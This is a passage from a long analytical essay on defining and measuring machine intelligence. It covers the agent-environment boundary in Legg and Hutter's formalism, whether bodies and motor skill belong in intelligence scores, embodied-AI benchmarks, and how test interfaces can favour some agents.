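Manual work is harder to judge than to price. Cleaners have a median wage, just as accountants do, and at $20 an hour GDPval's formula would value three hours of cleaning at $60. A grader can open a spreadsheet from anywhere, but someone has to visit a kitchen to see whether it is clean, and the tester has to provide the same dirty kitchen for every agent. RLI's judges see everything through a website, so the index also leaves out some purely digital work that is hard to assess that way, such as back-end programming.

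A vending machine needs someone to fill it, so in the original Vending-Bench the agent instructs a second AI agent, which stocks the simulated machine and collects the cash. Backlund and Petersson meant this second agent to represent the people or robots that an AI manager would work with. Andon Labs' staff may restock the company's real machines for a fee if the agent asks, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

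*AutoVend* (2026) includes that fee in its task. An agent manages a network of simulated vending machines that share a warehouse, and products in the warehouse can't be sold until someone makes a paid visit to stock the machines. Four of the five AI agents tested did worse than a simple program that manages stock by fixed rules. Like the payroll program that can outscore a learning agent, this program only has to do one job.

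Suppose a restocking visit costs $30 and each can sells for $1 more than it cost. A visit that adds 20 cans loses $10 even if they all sell, while one that adds 60 makes $30 if they all sell. The agent has to decide when a visit is worth paying for, but it never has to find the machine, open it or lift a crate. A robot that made the same decisions and did its own restocking would save the $30, minus the cost of its trip.

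## Whether the body belongs to the agent or to the environment

A robot might save $30 by restocking its own vending machines. Whether an intelligence score should credit the robot with that money depends on where the agent ends and the environment begins. Legg and Hutter's formal definition of an agent doesn't mention a body, and their mathematics provides no way to include one.

### An agent that only sends symbols

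In Legg and Hutter's formalism, an agent acts by picking a symbol from a finite list, such as left, right, up and down. The environment returns a symbol from another list, such as "warm" with a reward of 1 or "hot" with a reward of 0.3. Nothing else passes between them. Legg and Hutter mention that the agent could be a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. Υ would then depend on which buttons the person pressed and not on their physical strength.

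When a robot's controller sends "up" and a crate rises, the motors and the arm turn the symbol into a movement, so they belong to the rule μ that determines what happens next, along with gravity and the crate. Cameras belong there too, because they turn the state of the warehouse into observations. In control theory, a controller steers a "plant" such as a boiler or an aircraft, and a robot's own arm is part of the plant. Legg and Hutter remark that this is the same framework as theirs with the parts renamed.

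So a warehouse job with a strong arm is a different environment from the same job with a weak arm. Every agent's Υ score includes both, along with environments for every other body that a program can simulate. Oddly, simpler bodies count for more. If describing a second arm takes 20 extra bits, the two-armed version of a job gets about a millionth of the weight of the one-armed version.

Reinforcement learning researchers usually count an agent's body as part of the environment. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto recommend treating a robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensing hardware this way in most cases. But the boundary can move depending on what counts as an action, which Sutton and Barto allow to be anything from the voltage on a motor to the decision to go to graduate school. A controller that sets voltages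 has to work out how to move the arm, while one that sends "fetch crate 12" leaves that to the environment. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, similarly observes that researchers can formulate the same problem in different ways, often depending on how they treat a pre-processing step.

David Poole and Alan Mackworth follow the opposite convention in their AI textbook. In the section *Agents and Environments*, they define an agent as a body plus a controller, and note that the body can act without the controller, as in a human reflex. Under Legg and Hutter's convention, the environment produces the reflex. *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) puts the body in the environment but calls the division a modelling choice that should be assessed case by case.

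When a reader asked the AI researcher Richard Ngo why he defined intelligence in terms of cognitive tasks, while Legg and Hutter had used environments, he relied on the usual convention that the body is part of the environment. He explained that Legg and Hutter's agent performs only the abstract task of sending instructions to its body. Someone who didn't know this might take their one-sentence definition to mean that a physically stronger agent is more intelligent. Ngo added "cognitive" to rule that out while staying true to the spirit of the original. The word excludes lifting power, but people can still disagree about whether it covers perceptual skill.

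### A billion dollars, strength and charisma

Money raises the same difficulty as physical strength. In the forum exchange about the gift of a billion dollars, the user MichaelA argued that physical strength, charisma, good looks and powerful friends also help people achieve goals in many environments, yet nobody would call them intelligence. MichaelA suggested that intelligence helps an agent choose a plan and carry it out, whereas money or strength mainly helps with carrying it out.

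The commenter who replied that wealth is a fact about the state of the world thought MichaelA had confused the ability to achieve goals in a single fixed world, which is closer to power, with the ability to collect high reward across many worlds, which Υ measures.

MichaelA answered that a billion dollars would help someone in any job and any country between 1900 and 2020. Knowing when American presidents were born and died helps in far fewer situations, but people normally count factual knowledge as part of intelligence, so breadth alone doesn't distinguish intelligence from wealth. MichaelA also found it natural to treat strength and charisma as properties of a person, not of the environment. In humans, all these abilities depend entirely on the physical body, unless one accepts dualism, the view that mind and body are separate kinds of thing.

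The commenter answered that Υ evaluates learning algorithms. One algorithm can be more charismatic than another, in the sense that it has social skills or learns them easily, but it can't be physically stronger. Υ therefore distinguishes charisma from strength, which MichaelA had grouped together. A handsome face is part of the environment, unlike a persuasive sentence, which consists of symbols the agent chose.

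The commenter is right about the formalism, but MichaelA's point about human bodies still holds. A brain is as physical as an arm, so anyone who wants to score the brain alone needs a reason to exclude the rest of the body. The commenter agreed that the boundary becomes less clear once an agent is part of its environment. It seems fair to conclude, as MichaelA did, that the definition works given assumptions that Legg and Hutter set out in their full paper, but that the one-sentence version is inadequate without them.

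Starting wealth is the easier problem in practice, because a tester can change it. Suppose trader A earns 5% a month on any sum, and trader B earns 10%. If A starts with $10,000 and B with $1,000, A makes $500 in a month and B makes $100. If they start with the same amount, B makes twice as much as A. Vending-Bench avoids this problem by starting every agent with $500. To follow Υ more closely, a tester would try several starting balances, since an agent that handles $500 well might do badly with $5 million.

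### Two controllers and two arms

A tester can try the same approach with bodies. Suppose a warehouse can run either of two controllers, P and Q, on a robot with a strong arm or a weak one. Their hourly earnings are:

| Controller | With the strong arm | With the weak arm |
|---|---|---|
| P | $30 | $12 |
| Q | $40 | $16 |

Q earns a third more than P with either arm, so Q is the better controller. But if the manufacturers sell only P with the strong arm and Q with the weak arm, P's package earns $30 and Q's earns $16, which reverses the controllers' ranking.

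Both rankings are correct. A warehouse choosing between the two packages should buy the one with P, while an engineer choosing software for next year's robot should choose Q. Υ gives the engineer's ranking. It treats the two arms as two environments, and since Q earns more in each, Q scores higher whatever weights the environments have.

Nobody can say exactly how much of the $14 difference between the packages is due to the arm, because Q, the better controller, makes better use of a strong arm than P does. Giving Q the strong arm adds $24, and then replacing Q with P subtracts $10. If the swaps happen in the other order, replacing Q with P subtracts $4, and the strong arm then adds $18.

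*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and that whether something counts as an agent depends partly on which boundary one chooses. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of someone's perspective and not of the system. The objection has less force against a score, because anyone who measures P with the strong arm gets a score of $30, as long as the tester states that the arm is included.

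Now suppose that Q earns only $25 with the strong arm, perhaps because its cautious movements waste the extra power:

| Controller | With the strong arm | With the weak arm |
|---|---|---|
| P | $30 | $12 |
| Q | $25 | $16 |

P is better with the strong arm and Q is better with the weak one, so no ranking of the controllers holds for both bodies. To get a single score, the tester has to give the strong arm some share w of the weight:

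P: 30w + 12(1 − w)  
Q: 25w + 16(1 − w)

P scores higher than Q if w is above 4/9. If the tester uses Υ's weights for these two environments, a one-bit difference in program length can decide which agent scores higher. The environment with the shorter program then gets twice the weight of the other, so Q wins by $19 to $18 if that is the weak arm's environment, and P wins by $24 to $22 if it is the strong arm's.

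Another solution, if reward is read as dollars, is to charge for the arm. Suppose every robot comes with the weak arm and can rent the strong one by the hour. At a rent of $10, P takes the strong arm and keeps $20, while Q does better with the weak arm and earns $16. P stays ahead as long as the rent is below $14, and Q wins above that. This replaces an arbitrary weight with a market price, and it suits a warehouse that wants to make money. It is hard to accept as a measure of intelligence, because a fall in the price of robot arms would make P more intelligent than Q without changing either program.

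### Agents that the environment computes

These comparisons assume that a controller can move from one body to another and stay the same. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) lists a clear distinction between agent and environment as the first strong assumption of the standard model. Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* describes a setup in which sensory information comes in, motor commands go out and nothing else crosses the boundary. Real agents violate this, since an agent can damage itself by dropping an anvil on its own head, and a psychedelic mushroom alters how a person thinks as well as what they see.

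Υ can account for many physical changes to an agent. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) considers simulated agents that can lose limbs, or that need some resource to keep their eyesight sharp. Both cases fit into the environment μ, which can blur the observations or ignore a command to a missing limb. But full embodiment, as that paper defines it, makes the agent's policy part of the environment's state, along with its sensors and actuators. A falling crate that damages a robot's processor would change the policy π itself, which the environment can't do in Υ.

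*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a related failure. AIXI considers only environments that a program can approximate from below, and an environment that contains another AIXI isn't one of them. If two AIXIs traded in the same market, neither would consider the true environment as a possibility.

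In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) remove the boundary between agent and environment in two steps. They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can read and rewrite them, while a separate computer of unlimited power still runs the code. They call this a space-embedded agent. They then let the environment run the code too, which makes the agent space-time embedded. The agent can now die, and it has only as much computing power as the environment provides.

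Under Υ, two agents that always send the same symbols get the same score. If the environment can read their code, their scores may differ. Orseau and Ring point out that, for any space-embedded agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. For example, an employer could inspect each applicant's software and refuse to pay one particular program, however well it worked.

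For space-time-embedded agents, Orseau and Ring replace Υ with the expected utility of an initial program. Written out as a sum, it is:

V(π₁) = E(γ₁u₁ + γ₂u₂ + γ₃u₃ + …)

Here π₁ is the agent's initial program. The rule for what the universe does next, ρ, determines the probabilities used in the expectation. The utility u_t is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on everything that has happened to the agent up to step t. The γs set how much each step counts and add up to 1. The formula has no separate actions or observations. It uses one ρ, which should reflect everything the evaluator knows about the actual universe, instead of summing an agent's scores across many environments.

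The best agent is the initial program with the highest V among programs up to a certain length. Without that limit, the best program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret the limit as the number of bits that programmers are willing to write. The limit applies only at the start, and the program can grow afterwards if the environment allows it.

They illustrate the idea with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern they call its "heart". Utility is 1 as long as the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders can come in from outside and destroy the heart, so the best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. To protect its heart, the square may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them.

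A designer could use some of the cells in the initial square to build a shield, which the measure would then score as part of the agent. By the same logic, a robot's arm counts as part of the agent if it is in the initial design. With hourly earnings as the utility, the measure would score the two packages at $30 and $16, but it would not show how P and Q would do in each other's robots. Orseau and Ring note that the boundary between agent and environment may quickly blur or disappear once the automaton starts running, because the agent's cells interact with those around them.

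Wyeth and Hutter think this model captures every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau and Ring themselves say they lack insight into ρ. A tester who can't write down ρ can still switch an agent on in the real world and see what it earns, as Anthropic did with its shop. But that gives only one outcome in one place, whereas V is an expectation over possible outcomes.

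Wyeth and Hutter study a smaller change, which keeps the exchange of symbols. Their "joint AIXI" predicts its own actions and the environment's replies with a single model, as if the same laws produced both. They prove that, for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns even a very simple environment, such as a machine that pays $1 when the agent presses 1 and nothing when it presses 0. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 fixes this for all environments without randomness. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the sequences that cause the failure by itself.

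They are more hopeful about a version of AIXI that uses "reflective oracles", a mathematical device that lets an agent reason about environments containing agents like itself. This version still assumes unlimited computing power. Both proposals change the ideal agent and leave open how to score a robot with a damaged processor.

### Bennett's objection to intelligent software

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett rejects the idea of scoring software at all. In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he writes an agent's performance as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the program, f₂ is the interpreter that runs it, and f₃ is the body and surroundings in which it succeeds or fails. Changing f₂ can turn success into failure even if f₁ stays the same, so he considers any claim about f₁ alone subjective. Suppose a program outputs the code 01, which one robot's electronics translate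 as "lift" and another's as "let go". The same program would then move crates in the first robot and break them in the second.

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, compares this picture to Descartes' theory that the mind controls the body through the pineal gland, with the interpreter as the gland. In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025), f₂ is the hardware, and he likens f₁ to the mind and f₂ to the body, so the body has moved from f₃ to f₂ between papers. His argument works either way, because it needs only the premise that software doesn't determine the outcome by itself.

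The argument is sound for a file of source code but doesn't apply to Υ, which scores agents. Legg and Hutter define an agent as a rule that links histories to actions, so it already describes what a program does when it runs. If different hardware makes the program output different symbols, the results are two agents under this definition. If only the motors' response to the symbols differs, there is one agent in two environments.

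Bennett also relies on Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI's optimality depends on the choice of reference machine. That machine sets the weights of the environments and doesn't sit between a program and the world. Bennett admits that his notation is loose. The proof is much better evidence that the weights are subjective than that software can't be intelligent.

Bennett replaces the agent and environment with a task, which consists of a set of situations and the correct ways to complete them. He describes both in a "vocabulary", a finite set of facts that a system can physically realise with its sensors, actuators and memory. A policy is a constraint on how the system completes a situation, and one policy is weaker than another if it allows more completions. Bennett replaces the preference for short programs with a preference for the weakest policy that allows only correct completions of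 the situations seen so far.

One of Bennett's examples has six possible completions and two policies that both fit the known answers. The shorter policy has one term and allows two of the completions, while the longer one has two terms and allows four. Occam's razor favours the shorter policy, but Bennett prefers the longer one because it is weaker, meaning that it allows more completions. By his formula, a policy that allows w of the six completions has a probability of 2^w/2⁶ of being correct for a task chosen at random, which is 1/16 for the shorter policy and 1/4 for the longer one.

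Bennett tested this on binary arithmetic with 16 possible sums. A program learned a policy from some of the sums, then had to fill in a missing bit in all 16. With 14 examples of addition, the weakest policies got all 16 right in 68% of trials and the shortest policies in 24%. With six examples, the figures were 11% and 10%. This is decent evidence for preferring weak policies in a very small world, but it doesn't help settle whether a body is part of an agent.

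Bennett's formula also assumes that every task in a given vocabulary is equally likely. He argues anything else would mean the environment preferred some goals to others. But people do prefer some goals and pay for them. An employer who needs crates moved has no reason to give equal weight to every task that the robot's sensors and motors could define.

The body counts in Bennett's theory because it determines the vocabulary. He calls the vocabulary a bottleneck on intelligence, and his upper bound for a task requires both the best vocabulary and the best policy. A robot with better sensors can distinguish more situations, which may let it use a weaker policy that applies to more tasks. But he doesn't think more intelligence always helps, and doubts it would make people better drivers.

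To compare whole systems, Bennett calls system A more adaptable than system B if A can complete every task that B can and at least one more. Suppose the only tasks are to earn at least a given amount an hour. P with the strong arm can then do everything that Q with the weak arm can, and more, so it is more adaptable. But if reaching a jammed parcel is also a task, and only the weak arm is slim enough to do it, neither robot is more adaptable. A tester who wants a single ranking then has to decide how much reaching the parcel is worth.

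## Whether perception and manipulation are part of intelligence

Freeing a jammed parcel takes an arm slim enough to reach it, and the ability to work out where the parcel is caught and move the arm without making the jam worse. People who say that physical abilities have no place in an intelligence score mostly agree that the arm itself shouldn't count, but they may or may not want to exclude the ability to use it as well.

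### What it takes to fold a shirt

A robot that folds laundry needs hardware, skill and knowledge. Its hardware is the cameras, motors and fingers, which limit how much detail it can see and how firmly it can grip. Its skill is in using them, for example to find a sleeve in a crumpled heap or to close the fingers just enough to keep the cloth from slipping. Its knowledge is what it learns by handling clothes, for example that silk slides and wet towels sag.

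An engineer could measure each contribution by changing one thing at a time. Suppose a robot folds 10 shirts an hour. New fingers with the same control program raise that to 14, and a better program with the old fingers raises it to 20. A week of practice, starting with the original fingers and program, raises it to 16. The fingers then add 4 shirts an hour, the program 10 and the practice 6, though all three changes together might add more or less than 20.

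Practice also improves skill, so skill and knowledge overlap. Hardware is easier to separate from both. The engineer can copy the program and everything it has learned to a second robot, but that robot needs its own fingers. It then has the first robot's knowledge of how silk behaves without ever having touched silk. Even a language model with no body can describe how silk slides, because people who handled silk wrote that down.

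Hardly anyone wants an intelligence measure to count the quality of an agent's hardware. Legg and Hutter list poor eyesight as a source of bias in written tests, and an examiner who noticed it would presumably have the candidate wear glasses. *AI Evaluation* (2014) similarly says that AI deals with how a robot controls its sensors and motors, whatever their strength or energy consumption. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which excludes a robot's fingers but includes the program that moves them.

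### The case for counting skill

Seeing and grasping take a lot of computation, which is easy to overlook because they feel effortless to people. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated robots one colour image at a time, 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. The controller has to use the image and a written instruction to decide where to move the gripper and whether to open or close it. Continuing the series "a, d, g, j" takes far less inference, yet intelligence tests contain many such series. If continuing a series counts as intelligence, it is hard to justify excluding perception and manipulation.

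Although Υ treats the arm as part of the environment, it already counts this skill wherever a task requires it. An agent that receives raw pixels and sends motor commands has to find the sleeve itself. If the environment instead sends "sleeve, 30 cm to the left" and accepts the command "fold", the designer of the interface has done that work. The tester's choice of interface therefore determines how much perception and motor control the test includes.

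Psychologists have differed on whether to count perception and manipulation as part of intelligence. Francis Galton's early tests measured reaction times, hearing and physical coordination. Alfred Binet preferred more complex mental tasks, such as remembering digits and defining words, and his 1905 test predicted children's results at school. A test meant to predict success at carpentry might have kept the coordination tasks. The Wechsler test for adults does include assembling objects. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces the psychologist Kevin McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities, which lists touch, smell, bodily movement and psychomotor ability separately.

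The psychologist Stevan Harnad wants to test machines on everything people can do. In Turing's original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Harnad (1991) objects that people also recognise, handle and describe real objects. His Total Turing Test requires a robot that does all this so well that people can't tell its performance from a person's, though it may still look like a robot.

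Harnad argues, in part, that language depends on the body. Someone who knew no words couldn't learn their meanings from a dictionary, because every definition would lead only to more words, so some words need a connection to things outside language. He adds that many species can act without language, but he knows of none that has language without being able to act. He also finds it hard to imagine a machine that could chat coherently about objects forever without having encountered any.

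Language models have since come close to doing that. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, observe that these models already pass some versions of the Turing test. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, says ChatGPT surprised him but maintains that it understands nothing, because it has no direct connection between words and things and depends on connections already made by the people who wrote its training text. That argument may save his account of understanding, but his doubts about performance look mistaken. For Legg and Hutter, understanding matters only if it affects measurable performance, so the conversation would count toward Υ whether or not the model understood it.

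Harnad also thinks his test escapes the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument. Searle imagines following the rules of a Chinese-speaking program by hand. He would give the right replies without understanding a word, so he concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Harnad thinks a robot that sees is different, because seeing involves more than following rules for symbols. Searle could work through the robot's program with pencil and paper, but he couldn't do the work of its cameras that way.

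In *Reaping the Whirlwind*, the philosopher Larry Hauser (1993) objects that if language depends on the ability to act, any machine that passes the typed test must already have that ability, so the robot test adds nothing. If language doesn't depend on it, a machine could understand language perfectly and still fail the robot test. This is a good argument against using the Total Turing Test to find out whether a machine understands words, but it isn't an argument against testing how well a robot uses its hands.

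Embodied accounts of mind hold that thought depends on a body. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) calls embodiment the foundation of general intelligence and predicts that systems with rich senses and many ways to act will become highly capable. This prediction can be tested. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, sets a stricter standard for embodiment. An organism has to keep itself alive, so what happens around it matters to it. A robot that folds shirts doesn't meet this standard, however good its hands are, and Bruiger would credit its intelligence to the people who made it. That is a reason to reject scores like Υ for machines altogether, even if the test includes physical tasks such as folding laundry.

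Even if thought depends on a body, bodily skill need not be part of intelligence. Thought also depends on digestion, which IQ tests don't measure. If handling objects gives an agent knowledge that it couldn't get any other way, a test of that knowledge will detect it. The better reason to count perception and motor control as part of intelligence is that they require inference and learning.

### The case against

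Severe paralysis takes away a person's movement but not their intelligence. Hauser warns that the Total Turing Test could exclude blind, deaf and paralysed people from counting as thinking beings. Harnad had already replied that it is better to explain the normal case first, and that a mind can survive the loss of sight, though probably not the loss of every sense. Hauser doubts that there is a normal case, since people have a poor sense of smell compared with dogs, can't echolocate like bats, and individually can't do most of the things that people can do.

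Paralysis shows that an agent's hardware shouldn't count toward its intelligence, but it shows much less about whether motor skill should. After a spinal injury, the brain may still be able to plan the movements of a hand it no longer controls. Apraxia is a closer test of skill, because brain damage stops people from performing familiar movements although their muscles work. Most people would probably hesitate to call that a loss of intelligence, which is some reason to leave motor skill out. But they might hesitate just as much to say that someone who can no longer read after a stroke has lost intelligence, and many intelligence tests require reading.

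Critics can also object that a score that includes limbs mixes engineering with reasoning. A tester can avoid this by giving every controller the same robot, as with the warehouse controllers P and Q. The objection isn't a reason to ignore what the controllers do with that robot. However, any robot will favour a controller that has practised with a similar one.

### How definitions of general intelligence decide

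Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most of the mental work people can do, so anyone who defines it has to decide whether controlling a hand is mental work.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose "Levels of AGI" that grade systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. They write that physical ability "increases a system's generality, but should not be considered a necessary prerequisite". Their reasons are that most definitions of AGI concern non-physical tasks and that robots lag behind other AI. The lag means that a physical requirement would delay AGI, but it doesn't show that the requirement would be wrong. Their scale also doesn't count the extra generality, because it defines general systems by their range of non-physical tasks, so a system that learns to fold shirts stays at the same level.

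Google DeepMind's later framework does include motor control. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten mental faculties, including perception and generation. It defines generation as the "ability to produce outputs such as speech, text, motor movements, and computer control actions", and its detailed list includes the ability "to control a body or robotic actuators". The framework distinguishes carrying out an action from deciding on it, so planning to fold the sleeves first would count under a different faculty from moving the fingers. Legg co-authored both papers.

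Burnell and colleagues compare each system with a sample of adults, and regard a score below the median on any faculty as a significant weakness. They leave open how to combine the abilities within a faculty, so it is unclear whether a system without a body, such as a chatbot that writes superbly but can't move anything, would pass on generation. They are more lenient about the senses. A system may not need all of them, and the detailed list leaves out touch and smell for now.

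Burnell and colleagues want to measure speed but don't count it as a faculty, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections. Motor control depends on hardware at least as much, so by the same argument it could also go in a separate category.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measure "core cognitive capabilities rather than physical abilities such as motor skills or tactile sensing", because they are interested in the mind and not in "the quality of its actuators or sensors". That reason applies to hardware, but they exclude skills too. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, they leave out six physical or sensory abilities on McGrew's list, even though McGrew is a co-author of their paper.

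Seeing and hearing still count, each for 10% of the total score. A little motor control counts too, because in one of the speed tests, worth 1%, the system uses a mouse to draw as many circles as it can in 20 seconds. GPT-5 scored 57% overall. If motor control were an eleventh ability with equal weight and GPT-5 scored zero on it, its total would fall to 52%, and no system without motor control could score above 91%.

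Definitions based on economic value give a different answer. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which taken literally includes cooking and plumbing. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI means to include physical work, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. This is weak evidence, since a company can drop a project without changing its definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that make human labour obsolete, which includes physical tasks, "unlike AGI". They also reject profit as a sign of AGI, since the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

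Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a comment in *Nature* in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current language models are already AGI. They say AGI doesn't need a body because "motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence." They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and like Legg, they cite Stephen Hawking as an example.

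Two readers of Daily Nous disagreed. Will Conner replied that critics think general intelligence requires an agent to receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, not to have a human body. This is a fair correction, but a program that trades shares also gets feedback, so the requirement doesn't show that hands matter. Daniel Story pointed out that the four researchers define AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do. If motor control is one of those tasks, the alien may be intelligent but lacks a core human ability. The word "almost" allows some exceptions, but the researchers would still have to explain why motor control should be one.

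Separability alone doesn't explain this. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, so those abilities are evidently separable in machines, yet the definition counts both.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that "privileging the mental over the physical is a normative choice", and that physical tasks seem no harder to define than mental ones. That is right about AGI, which is a goal people set for themselves. *Physical AI* (2026) calls the broader goal "physical AGI". A system with physical AGI would have to act effectively in many environments and with different bodies, and learn more when it didn't know enough, without being redesigned for each task.

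### Whether general ability carries over to robots

The choice of definition would matter less if general ability reliably carried over to robot control, because a test of mental tasks would then also predict how well an agent uses its hands. Zhang and colleagues tested whether ability carries over, using 24 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Some were fine-tuned versions of others. The researchers added the same kind of small control module to each model, less than 1% of its parameters, and trained the whole system on robot data.

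They tested the resulting controllers in three simulators. One test had 1,000 sequences of five tasks. Another had 24 trials in each of four scenes, with tasks such as picking up a carrot or stacking a cube. The last had 50 trials of each of ten longer tasks. The robots had no sense of touch and no information about their joint positions, so the results depended on how well each model used images and text.

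Models with general training consistently did better than models trained from scratch. But a model's results on ordinary tests of vision and language didn't predict well how it would control a robot. Kosmos-2, for example, beat Qwen2.5-VL in some of the simulators, although Qwen2.5-VL was among the best open models for general use. Extra training in skills such as judging depth or pointing at objects didn't reliably improve robot control.

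The main weakness was in vision rather than language. Performance improved consistently when Zhang and colleagues trained the model's image-processing component on information relevant to control. Picking up a shirt apparently requires different visual abilities from describing one. However, most of these models were small, with 1 to 10 billion parameters.

A newer comparison is more favourable to general systems. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) sets an agent called Astra, presumably OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, against systems that include π0.5, a model built to control robots. Some of the scores, out of 100, were:

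| Task | Precision needed | Astra | π0.5 | Best of nine systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a remote control in its holder | Low | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Put a bookmark on a book | Low | 90 | 55 | 90 |
| Put soap in a dish | Medium | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Install a gear | High | 15 | 10 | 50 |
| Collect coffee beans | High | 0 | 30 | 50 |

Astra averaged 76 across eight tasks that needed little precision, while π0.5 averaged 54. Astra did badly on both high-precision tasks in the table. Two tasks are too few to prove much, but one would expect this pattern if general ability helps an agent recognise objects and decide what to do with them, without giving it fine control of a gripper.

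*Butter-Bench* (2025) found a much larger gap between models and people. Language models controlled a robot through six household tasks, including delivering butter. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%, while people averaged 95%. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had tuned for robots, completed only 27%. All six models, which are now out of date, scored 0% on a task called "Notice Absence", which people completed every time. Judging by the task's name, the models failed to draw a conclusion from what the robot observed, so stronger motors wouldn't have helped.

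Either side can use these results. Psychologists infer general intelligence from the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. If robot control correlates only weakly with other abilities, it is a poor sign of general intelligence, which favours leaving it out. But the weak correlation also means that a score without robot control wouldn't show whether an agent could fold a shirt. Υ doesn't require abilities to correlate. An agent that can't control a gripper loses the reward wherever the task requires one. For example, a laundry that pays per folded shirt would pay the agent nothing, even if its plan for folding them was excellent.

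## Comparing agents with different senses and limbs

Even a tester who wants to exclude perception and motor skill from the score has to present each problem to the agent and receive an answer. A laundry robot takes in camera images and a chatbot takes in text, so the test's interface (the form in which it presents observations and accepts actions) can favour one of them regardless of how well either reasons. Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested robots.

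David Wechsler thought early IQ tests relied too heavily on words. As Legg and Hutter recount, this put deaf people and non-native speakers at a disadvantage, so he added nonverbal problems and reported a profile of scores alongside the overall IQ. Testing animals is harder, because people tend to design tests around human senses, movements and motives. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by other senses, so an experimenter who used only coloured lights might underrate them.

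Sometimes the difficulty is in communicating the answer. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, point out that Stephen Hawking could hear well but could reply only slowly, through assistants and speech equipment, so he would have done badly on a conventional test. They also describe Kate Allatt, whose doctors thought she was in a vegetative state until somebody realised she could spell out words by blinking. Before that discovery, she would have scored zero on any test.

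How long a test displays information can also affect the comparison. A chimpanzee named Ayumu can note the positions of the numbers 1 to 9 after seeing them for 60 milliseconds, while many people struggle to place even one. A tester might conclude that chimpanzees have better memories than people if the numbers appear that briefly, but the opposite if they appear for a minute.

### Four ways to choose an interface

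Any single interface suits some agents better than others, so a comparison can be unfair even when every agent uses the same one. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes a 960-line program, written as a student project, that beat the human average on some IQ tests. It could continue number series and attach prefixes and suffixes using a list of 25,143 words, and it scored at chance on everything else. IQ tests don't check for abilities that nearly all people share, so they didn't detect that the program lacked them.

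A spatial interface has the opposite bias. In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) decided against a two-dimensional grid because people and many animals are born with abilities that help them navigate one. Blind people might have difficulty with a grid, and a program with a built-in distance formula would score higher without being more intelligent.

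Dowe and Hernández-Orallo want to keep the task the same and adapt the interface to each agent. A sighted person might get a drawing of a maze and a blind person a raised map of it. They require that an interface neither add nor hide information about the task. One way to make this precise is to require a one-to-one mapping between the observations in one interface and those in another. They note that the mapping can take computation, so it needs further limits.

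Chess shows how much those limits matter. Suppose one interface lists the legal moves in alphabetical order, and another lists them from best to worst, as ranked by a chess engine. An agent with unlimited time could work out the ranking from the board, so the ranked list adds no information. But an agent that always picks the first move would play as well as the engine if given the ranked list, and very badly if given the alphabetical one. A tester could also encrypt the board, which would lose no information but would leave nearly every agent unable to play well.

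Another option is to try many interfaces and keep the best result. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo write this as:

U(π) = max Υ(π, θ), over all configurations θ

Here θ is a choice of timing and resolution, and Υ(π, θ) is agent π's score on the test under that choice, given as much time as the agent needs. This would give Hawking extra time to reply. But if θ could be any interface, every agent would get the same top score, even a program that only sends the letter "a", because some interface translates that "a" into the best move in each position.

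The restriction to timing and resolution avoids this, but the tester can never be sure they have found the best configuration, so Dowe and Hernández-Orallo expect the result to be an underestimate. A long search can also train the agent, which makes the result too high. The tester can prevent this by resetting a program between trials, but can't reset a person. Luck also raises the maximum. If an agent has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly with any of 20 interfaces, and the tester asks 100 questions with each, the best of the 20 results will be about 59% on average. The tester should therefore repeat the test with the winning interface and report the second result.

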